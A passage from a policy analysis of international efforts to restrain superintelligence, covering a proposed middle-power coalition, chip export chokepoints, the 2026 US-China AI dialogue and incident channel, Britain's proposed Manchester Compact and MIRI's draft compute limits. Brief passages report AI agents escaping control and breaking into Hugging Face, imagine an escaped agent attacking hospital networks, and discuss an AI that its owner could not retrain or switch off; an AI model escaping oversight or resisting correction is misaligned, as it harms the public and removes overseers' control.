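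The authors hope that the coalition would never need the top step. The disadvantages of staying outside would increase as the coalition grew. They expect that one superpower would eventually see that it could badly damage the other's AI programme by joining. Once it joined, the other superpower would be alone against the rest of the world.

Whether a superpower would make that choice depends on how it rates its own chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each superpower values winning the race at 1, a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at 0.5, and a rival's victory or a disaster at 0. Both superpowers think any project has a 30% chance of losing control. If the leader has a 60% chance of finishing first, racing is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to it. Joining is worth 0.5 times the chance that the enlarged coalition stops the rival, so the leader should join only if it thinks that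 chance is above 84%. The table also shows the effect of coalition penalties that reduce the value of racing by 0.1.

| | Confidence needed without penalties | Confidence needed with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, 60% chance of finishing first | 84% | 64% |
| Trailing state, 40% chance | 56% | 36% |

The penalties are meant to make joining more attractive to both states, and they do. But the trailing state, probably China at present, is easier to win over. A coalition made up largely of American allies could therefore end up enforcing an agreement with China against the United States. The example also depends heavily on the 30% risk of losing control. If the leader saw no such risk, it would join only if it faced penalties and was practically certain that the coalition would stop its rival.

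The coalition's timing matters as much as its size. The authors think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early. But once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it.

### Who could meet the entry condition

The obvious founders would be rich democracies that already regulate or test AI. The figures below are approximate 2025 values, with GDP at market exchange rates.

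| | GDP, trillions of dollars | Population, millions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 450 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 123 |
| Britain | 4.0 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 41 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| Total | 33.6 | 735 |
| World | 117 | 8,230 |
| Needed for 20% | 23.4 | 1,650 |

These five have about 29% of world GDP, well above the threshold, but only 9% of the population, which leaves them more than 900 million people short. India, with about 1.46 billion people, could close the gap alone. Without India, the coalition would need several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, which together have about 990 million people, just enough to close the gap.

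India would therefore have a strong bargaining position, but it has shown little sign of wanting this role. It was not among the first signatories of the September call, even though the call created no duties. India has also stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades because it considers the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair. A ban on superintelligence might answer part of that objection because it would apply equally to everyone, but India would still want to know what it would get in return for giving up American AI services.

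The European Union and India could meet the condition on their own, with about 22% of the world's GDP and 23% of its population. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which dominate important parts of the chip supply chain, together have about 3% of GDP and 1% of the population. The condition measures how large and representative a coalition is, but most of the coalition's power over AI would come from a few small members.

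A coalition of the minimum size would also be economically weaker than its opponents. The United States alone has about 26% of world GDP, and the United States and China together have about 43%. Taipei Times (2026) presents the more hopeful view that a united group of middle powers could rival the influence of both, because its members are strong in different fields, but it also calls the EU an "incomplete" superpower, held back by its history and institutions. A coalition with a fifth of the world economy is far from Barrett's tipping point in ordinary trade, so it would have to rely on chips.

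### What the chip suppliers could withhold

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it produces around 70 a year. The light source alone contains more than 450,000 components, and the German company Zeiss is the only maker of the machines' mirrors. No competing method has come close to replacing EUV for making leading chips.

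The next two steps are almost as concentrated. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), American companies design most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, in only a couple of plants. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* describes this market as a Korean duopoly of SK Hynix and Samsung, although MIRI counts the American company Micron as a third major supplier.

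If these suppliers stopped deliveries, the effects would arrive at different speeds. The timings below are rough judgements.

| Supply withdrawn | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| New ASML machines | Expansion of advanced chip plants, after a year or more | Production on installed machines |
| ASML's engineers and spare parts | Part of existing production, probably within months | Use of finished chips |
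| TSMC's production in Taiwan | Most new AI chips, within months | Smaller output from plants elsewhere, including TSMC's in Arizona |
| Korean memory | Assembly of many new AI chips, once stocks ran out | Micron's production |

None of these measures would switch off chips already in data centres. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run models, and China 4.6 million. If a tenth of the American stock failed every year and nobody could replace it, 10.4 million would remain after three years, more than twice China's initial stock. CSIS also argues that national totals matter less than how much computing power a country can concentrate in one laboratory. A government determined to finish first could move chips from serving customers to training a single model, and might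 progress faster for a while despite the embargo.

An embargo could still slow development greatly, because developers rely on having more and better chips each year. MIRI adds that old chips wear out and become uncompetitive. But the earlier paper by the proposal's authors concedes that a superpower could probably build its own supply chain in a handful of years. An embargo would give it a strong reason to do so, and the suppliers could not then threaten it with another embargo.

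China has already had to work without EUV machines, which the Netherlands has kept from it since 2019. Its chipmaker SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), this makes the company's advanced chips 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalents, and as few as a fifth of SMIC's chips may work. SMIC nevertheless produces small numbers of chips close to the frontier. A coalition could do further damage by ending sales and maintenance of the older machines, but a new embargo would hurt the United States much more than China, because the United States still has more access to lose. This imbalance would be obvious to Washington and would make the coalition look partisan even if its rules were neutral.

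### How free the suppliers are

A supplier has leverage only if it can withstand the consequences of stopping supply. *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests this through interviews with former American and Dutch officials who took part in negotiations from 2022 to 2024 over sales of ASML's older machines to China. The researcher who conducted the interviews publishes as Dylan and formerly led policy work at AISI.

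The Dutch government seemed at first to have considerable influence. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China, partly to show allies that it would share the cost. The Dutch and US governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, but the Netherlands let ASML keep shipping under licence for about a year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

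The Americans then lost patience, and in October 2023 they extended their own law to some of ASML's less advanced machines. The Dutch government later adopted matching controls. In December 2024 the United States also used its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology. One former official called this rule a "pistol on the table" from the start. Officials said they had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

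American law has this much force because ASML depends on the United States. The company makes EUV machines under an American government licence, and its subsidiary in San Diego builds their light source. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to American customers, the United States could cut off the supply of parts, and ASML would soon have nothing to deliver to anyone. Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the other side cannot easily replace the product, the cut-off hurts the other side more than the supplier, and the supplier can withstand escalation in other fields for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the second, and it would struggle with the third.

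The case is an imperfect test because the two governments disagreed about how soon to stop selling to China, and the Netherlands never tried to deny anything to the United States. A larger coalition might also do better on the third condition, since an EU that retaliated together could withstand more pressure than one member. But a future American president might be less patient with allies than Biden was.

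Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* takes the opposite view, arguing that the United States could lose one of its few tools for holding back Chinese AI if the Netherlands merely signalled that its export controls were conditional. Loosening them may be a more credible threat than an embargo, because ASML would gain sales if the Netherlands carried it out. But the threat would be useless to a coalition against superintelligence, because carrying it out would give more computing power to China, one of the two states the coalition wants to stop. The United States could also respond by withholding parts from ASML.

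Taiwan and South Korea would find it even harder to defy the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and American troops help to protect South Korea from the North. An embargo on the United States would put that protection at risk in return for a benefit shared by the whole world. Taiwan also has an unusual legal problem, because most of the likely members do not recognise it as a state. The agreement would depend on Taiwan, so they would need a special arrangement to let it join.

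### The objections and the authors' replies

Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what it would take to influence American and Chinese AI from outside, but thinks it shows that this cannot be done. The strategy requires members to commit everything, gives them no way out if it goes wrong, and rewards any member that defects. He calls it "an outright impossible sell" to governments with different politics. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal. He can imagine them using it in desperation if AI ruined their economies, a prospect he treats as a danger to stability.

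Leicht also believes the proposal would do harm just by becoming well known. Middle powers with strained budgets would distrust a movement that asked them to sacrifice their own interests for a global mission, and Americans would see an attempt to regulate their economy without their votes. The American objection has some merit, but people in other countries don't get a vote on American AI either, and they would share the consequences of a disaster.

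The most practical difficulty is that Washington could deal with members individually, threatening one with tariffs and offering another cheap access to the best models. Each country would lose a great deal by refusing, while its departure alone would hardly change the coalition's chance of success. When critics raised this, one of the authors acknowledged that the first version did not address it and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Such penalties might hold a large coalition together, but in a small one they would have to outweigh what the world's largest economy could offer, and they might also discourage countries from joining.

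Other middle-power coalitions have failed for similar reasons. Nagy and Ping (2025) argue in *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers* that unequal power, economic dependence and defection undermine sustained cooperation. Their cases include the lack of a coordinated response to American tariff threats. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts* notes that Japan and South Korea repeatedly answered American trade pressure with separate deals, although they would have been stronger together. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the American under secretary of defence for policy, wrote in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, though his government would benefit if they believed this.

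Trade disputes are an imperfect comparison, because a country can negotiate an exemption from a tariff but not from human extinction. The authors rely on this difference in their main reply, which is that no trade deal would tempt leaders who really believed that the best possible outcome of the race was an all-powerful America that could dismantle their state. They accept that the coalition therefore needs deep conviction among its members. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes a similar point about enforcement. Leaders may be unwilling to back their threats with force, but those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably follow through.

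That reply explains how a committed coalition could hold together, but not how governments would become so committed. That commitment would also have to survive elections in a couple of dozen democracies. An incident that convinced so many governments of the danger would probably worry officials in Washington and Beijing too, and an agreement that included both might then be possible. The coalition is most useful in the narrower case where middle powers become convinced and the United States and China do not.

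The proposal's answer to the objection about timing is less confident. Critics say that if American or Chinese leaders expect superintelligence within two to five years, they will put up with almost any economic cost. One author agrees that this is reasonable, and says it is why the proposal includes self-defence. Economic measures could still slow the superpowers while other states prepared a military deterrent. But this makes the plan most dangerous when it starts late, because members would be threatening force before they had built up much trust or strength.

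Some supporters of a ban defend agreements that only some countries join at first. MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the plants that make them and access to cloud computing. But it expects the United States and China to join early and bear much of the initial cost of monitoring, which would leave outside only countries with few chips and no way to make more. Under the middle-power proposal, the countries outside would own most of the world's AI chips, employ most of the leading researchers and be able to attract others, so MIRI's reasons for optimism about partial membership mostly become reasons for doubt.

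A ban could also fail after both powers joined. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues that plans for surviving superintelligence are useless if competitive pressure can defeat them. A reader objects that the same pressure would encourage secret projects, and that one success would defeat the ban. A reply under the essay says that governments aware of the danger would treat a secret project as close to a declaration of war. It concedes that a ban would not solve the problem forever, but says it would give people some extra decades to work on it.

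### Bargaining for access instead

Most advice to middle powers instead assumes that the United States and China will keep building more powerful AI and that other countries should secure a tolerable place. Brookings advises middle powers not to seek complete self-sufficiency or cut valuable partnerships. Chatham House suggests that a country with a speciality such as chipmaking could trade it for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Its example of a dependent country that is still a valued partner is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to get favourable terms from the United States.

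Forethought, a research organisation, has developed a version of this strategy for superintelligence. It expects American companies to build superintelligence but thinks the United States will need its allies to stay ahead of China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also argues that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. In Forethought's plan, allies would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and in return ask for the same commercial access as American companies and similar access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, buying large stakes in AI companies and using so much AI that the companies would not want to lose their business.

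The allies need a credible alternative to a bargain, and the only one Forethought sees is threatening to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States refuses them access. Later, they might demand the means to disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Forethought admits that such ideas are far outside normal politics. Sales to China would also face the same American controls that limited the Dutch, so this strategy relies on much of the same leverage as the coalition does.

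Access might not protect a country once superintelligence exists, so the second part of the plan concerns how developers build it. Allies would insist on a system that refuses to help any state, including its owner, attack or dominate them. The United States could still grow much richer than everyone else. But for this restriction to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain, switch off or replace the system. Forethought calls this an extreme and irrevocable transfer of power to AI. Inspectors would also have to check much more than the training run to find out whether people using other AI systems could defeat this one.

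A third option is for middle powers to develop advanced AI themselves instead of bargaining. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources to do this. It argues that they must now choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind without them. Forethought doubts that they could catch up with the United States. A successful project would make them less dependent, but it would also add another developer to the race.

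Governments are easier to persuade to bargain than to join the coalition. Each step benefits the country that takes it, so Washington has less chance to tempt members away, and a government can stop halfway without disaster. This fits Leicht's advice that middle powers should pursue their own interests. Access to foreign models is also a real concern after the June directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

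But the strategy does little to prevent loss of control and might make it more likely. Allies that provide chips, money and sites for data centres help American companies build faster. Forethought lists shorter timelines as a possible downside of alerting middle powers to the stakes. It recommends that they ask for a slowdown if one country is heading for total dominance, but thinks the United States might refuse. If developers then lost control of their system, guaranteed access to it would be worthless.

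Middle powers could use the same leverage for more limited safety demands. In return for continued supplies, they might ask for prompt reports of serious incidents, access for their evaluators, and, as Forethought suggests, details of how the US government's most powerful AI systems are supposed to behave. These measures would not stop a race to superintelligence, but the United States would lose much less by agreeing to them than by fighting its suppliers, and the suppliers would not have to risk their economies and defence.

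## The US–China talks of 2026 and Britain's proposed compact

While other governments looked for ways to influence the United States and China, the two countries began talking to each other. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at meetings in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Both governments are therefore directly involved in at least one process about AI risk. So far they have promised little more than to keep talking and to set up a way of reporting incidents.

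### From Geneva to Beijing

At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later the two presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, count that agreement as progress. It was also an easy promise, because neither country was known to want a machine to make the decision, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

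On 19 May 2026 China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to revive talks on AI between their governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks had followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific exchange. According to an analysis from Fudan University that month, the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, so the dialogue would probably lean towards export controls and other trade matters.

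The arrangement has a practical advantage because the trade teams meet often, and they had reached their eighth round of consultations by September. But they specialise in tariffs and farm exports, not in testing AI models. The AI dialogue also now depends on good trade relations, so it could end if the trade truce collapses. In September the leaders extended that truce by only two months.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

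US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. His reason was that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China disclosed less, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the subject. Officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

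After the Washington summit that week, each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching lines from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and from the Chinese State Council. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

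The most visible difference is the name. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI, while the State Council calls them the AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Despite its American name, the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

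Berkowitz also points out that neither side has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each must tell the other. The channel is less clearly specified than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators have compared it. The 1963 hotline agreement had an annex specifying the equipment at each end and the route of the cable, while each government's 2026 statement gave the new channel one sentence. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing it as something the two governments planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). It was therefore not available to carry warnings about the wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks in October.

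If the governments build it, the channel could help most after a company loses control of an AI agent. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and started damaging American hospital networks, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick call from Beijing could prevent that and help the hospitals stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so American officials would want proof, such as the agent's logs or the company's agreement to shut it down. The logs would reveal something about the company's technology, which gives Beijing a reason to call late or not at all.

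A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. California's SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, and they report to the state, not the federal government. Unless both countries require developers to report serious incidents to national officials within hours, warnings could arrive late even if the diplomatic channel itself is fast.

In his November speech Bessent said the two governments would also use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in charge. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that these plans include no commitment to slow AI development. Sharing test methods could make a careless developer safer without either country giving up much, but each government would still decide whether its companies had to run the tests and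 what to do about a bad result.

China has not accepted the dialogue as a substitute for wider talks. Asked in September whether it was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China wanted to continue it but regarded the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington prefers to deal directly with Beijing, without what Trump calls a "globalist scheme". Neither government has agreed to restrict its companies through either process.

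### Shenzhen and the chip restrictions

Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The meeting went ahead, so a dispute over chips need not stop the two governments from discussing safety. But Xi's main requests in September had included looser chip controls. By leaving chips out of the AI talks, the United States is leaving out the concession it could most easily offer in return for a serious commitment.

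The longer the United States waits to use chips as a bargaining tool, the less China may need them. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China is building its own supply.

Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow them. Guardrails consistent with both statements could require very little.

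The understanding on military AI is more specific, but Bessent described it in three ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a human. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would violate the first version but probably not the other two. Under all three, an officer's approval of a computer's list of targets after a few seconds might count as human involvement.

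Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An outside observer could hardly tell whether a person approved a strike. That same month, American diplomats helped prevent treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which suggests that the US government prefers a promise it can interpret for itself. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't restrict which models companies can train or release.

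The table shows what is publicly known about each result. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but it is not specifically about AI.

| Result | What is written down | Who carries it out | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | A sentence or two in each government's statement | Bessent and He Lifeng led the first session, within the trade talks | It can see whether meetings happen |
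| Incident channel | One sentence in each statement | Not announced | No method announced |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No definition; Trump described them in an interview | Not announced | No method announced |
| Humans in military decisions | No published terms; Bessent described them in an interview | Presumably the armed forces | No method announced |

None of these results requires a developer to test a model, delay a release or report an incident. Preventing the worst harms may require both governments to take part, but the first six months of their talks show how little their participation can achieve. The EU, acting without either of them, has imposed more duties on American developers than the two governments have imposed on anyone through their talks.

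### Common ground in the two countries' documents

The dialogue could still become more useful if the two governments worry about the same dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared concerns in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

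They found strong agreement on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. They also found strong agreement on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, outside audits and licensing. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information.

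So agreement is strongest on matters that have little to do with catastrophe. On the hard problems, the details are more informative than the overall grade.

| Subject | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Frequent concern, focused on how much AI adds to what a person could already do | Fewer mentions; one benchmark treats hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, beside gambling and pornography |
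| Hacking | Concern about autonomous cyber capabilities | A safety standard mentions that AI could write malware |
| Self-replication and evading human control | Widely discussed | Some evidence of concern |
| Theft of model weights | Developers to report how they protect weights | Companies and a standards body discuss how to prevent leaks |

Banning certain content and testing for dangerous capabilities can lead to very different safeguards. A developer complying with a content ban will check whether its model refuses to name a poison, while one testing for capabilities will also check whether the model could guide a patient amateur through the whole process of making it. American and Chinese officials could both report that they test for chemical risks and mean different things, so the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be useful.

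Parts of the study are now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive branch, many of them from a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some continuity between administrations. They also excluded state laws, so repeating the study with newer documents would still miss SB 53. On the Chinese side, agreement may have grown since the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addressed both hard problems in 2025. Compared with 2024, the Chinese government may therefore now write more about these dangers and the White House less.

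Shared wording in documents meant for domestic readers also does not show what either government would give up. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. They mainly recommended that the two governments discuss how to test models for capabilities relevant to national security and how to keep such models from criminals and terrorists. The governments have taken up testing, at least according to Bessent. Keeping such models from criminals and terrorists would be harder for China because its companies release open-weight models.

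### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point after which it would improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

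The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China are both members and the group is much smaller than the UN. Britain has also brought them together before. At its AI Safety Summit in 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration required nothing of developers, and China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul.

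Parts of the Compact are close to what Trump and Xi have already accepted. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, and the incident channel is a narrow form of disclosure. Britain could ask both governments to extend the channel's warnings to other countries whose people or networks are in danger. The independent checks would be new, since neither government has offered the other a right to inspect its developers. Washington briefly objected even to AISI's voluntary tests.

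Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the Compact needs both powers. That is right if the Compact is meant to change how companies build frontier models, but it leaves Britain with an awkward choice. A text that both powers would sign at once is likely to resemble the "minimum guardrails", while a stronger one might be adopted without the United States, as the G20's Johannesburg declaration was.

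Britain could avoid part of this choice by agreeing on a general text with everyone and a more demanding annex with those who are willing. States that sign the annex could promise to share incident reports and accept one another's test results. The annex could stay open to the United States and China, and it would at least prepare definitions and forms for them to adopt later.

A British law would make the Compact more convincing, and a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids rules that might conflict with a later agreement, but it also means Britain will ask other governments to require disclosure and independent checks before it requires them itself.

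### Third states as brokers and certifiers

Britain acts as a convener in such a plan. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) proposes a more ambitious role for "technological swing states", countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India that have technical ability and ties to both powers.

The theory starts from the premise that modern AI is hard to understand. Even someone with access to a model's weights may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and governments have military ones. Regulators therefore rely more on procedures such as audits, certificates and required records than on explaining a model. In Tran's view, this moves authority from the people who build models to whoever runs trusted procedures. When the United States and China cannot check each other's claims, a capable state that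 both trust could certify those claims or translate between the two countries' rules.

Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines. Regulators required clinical trials, approved drugs in stages and watched for harm after sale, but did not insist on knowing exactly how a drug worked. A certifier could likewise report that a model had passed agreed tests without revealing its design to the rival government.

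How much this would help depends on whether the certifier dares to give a bad verdict. Take a version of the trust dilemma described earlier in which a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts that chance at 40%. A good certifier approves 90% of states that keep their promise and 20% of those that cheat. After an approval, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to

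0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%,

which is enough for the state to hold back too. If the certifier fears retaliation and approves 80% of cheats, the same approval raises the chance only to about 43%, and the state should still race. South Korea depends on American protection and Chinese trade, so both powers would have ways to press it for a favourable verdict.

The comparison with medicines also leaves out two sources of a regulator's strength. The regulator can forbid the sale of a drug, and a company must submit the drug for approval in order to sell it. A broker between great powers could not forbid anything and would see only the models that each government chose to submit, but the rival's greatest fear might be an undisclosed training run. Finding hidden runs requires technical verification, which a certificate cannot replace.

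Recent events do not suggest that either power is looking for a certifier. American and Chinese officials met directly throughout 2026. Washington hesitated to let Britain, a close ally, test American models, so it would probably hesitate more if Singapore were to report the results to Beijing. A similar offer failed in 1986, when six countries, including Sweden and India, proposed to monitor a halt in American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was receptive, but the United States declined because it wanted to keep testing, and the offer of neutral monitors did not change that.

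Third countries also have their own goals. Tran describes how swing states delay commitments and align selectively to keep access to both powers' technology. That may serve South Korea or India well, but a country that benefits from ambiguity between two rivals has some reason to preserve it.

Smaller tasks look more realistic. Singapore's testing institute could apply one published method to models from both countries without seeing anything secret. A third state could also help write a common definition of a serious incident. This work would give the dialogue better material without requiring either government to trust foreigners with its most sensitive systems.

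### Whether outsiders brought the two governments to talk

People who favor pressing ahead without the United States and China often hope that pressure from other countries, or a frightening incident, will eventually bring the two powers in. The talks of 2026 look at first like an example, because they came after a summer of AI agent escapes and in the same week as a Security Council debate and an appeal by 22 leaders.

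Trump and Xi agreed to hold the dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have prompted that agreement. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that by 21 July officials were planning talks on frontier models for September. Bessent announced the notification proposal on 20 September, a day before Finland and Norway launched the leaders' appeal and three days before Amodei asked the Security Council for something similar. Neither public appeal can have prompted the proposal, although officials may have known of them in advance.

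Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Xi's remark about human control closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. This is weak evidence that they influenced him, because China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and the speakers may have borrowed it from China.

According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. But that conference also came after the agreement in May, and their explanation flatters the Chinese government. A simpler explanation is that both leaders wanted to stabilise relations, and AI was one of several subjects on which they could announce progress. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk,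 Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the dialogue alongside new channels for trade and investment.

The summer's incidents may still have shaped what the governments discussed. The announcement in May was only about holding a dialogue, and the proposal for incident warnings became public two months after the Hugging Face attack. This timing could reflect the influence of the incidents or an ordinary wish to avoid military misunderstandings. Incidents can also push governments apart. After the autumn's cyberattacks, Bessent argued that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for its own laboratories to stay ahead.

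Dated drafts would settle much of this. If American officials were already working on a notification system in June, the Hugging Face attack cannot have been its origin. If the system first appeared in a draft after July that mentioned escaped agents, there would be a strong case that the attack prompted it. The eventual definition of a reportable incident will also be a clue. A channel designed in response to the summer's events should cover agents that escape during tests, even when they harm only private companies, whereas one designed for military crises might cover only events that a government could mistake for an attack.

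The United States and China can adopt an idea for their own reasons and let other countries take the credit, so adoption alone would not show that outside pressure had worked. The clearest evidence would be a concession that neither power wanted and that one of them made only after other countries had asked for it and offered or threatened something. Independent checks on developers would be a good test, since the Manchester Compact calls for them and neither Trump nor Xi has done so.

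## Draft agreements that would include both states

Researchers have written plans for a binding agreement that are much more detailed than anything the two governments have discussed. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the research institute MIRI published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers had shown that they could build it safely. People could keep using the AI services they already had.

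Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with the two leading states and is meant to bring in all the others. Scher's team admitted that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, but wanted a text ready in case that changed.

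### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could act only if both agreed. Its members would set policy, pay for the agreement and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor training and decide which research was too dangerous.

The head of the Technical Body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other governments could join the agreement, and the Council could invite them to its discussions, but they would have no vote unless the Council made them members.

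### Limits on training

The draft sets its limits in terms of the computation that a training run uses.

| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Not allowed |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Not allowed |

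The ban on new models starts at a training compute limit that is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. Many of these models have public weights, so the draft does not ban their use, only substantial improvements to them.

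Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation as a rough substitute that inspectors can measure. They set the limit low because they did not know at what level the danger begins. The Technical Body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless a Council member objected.

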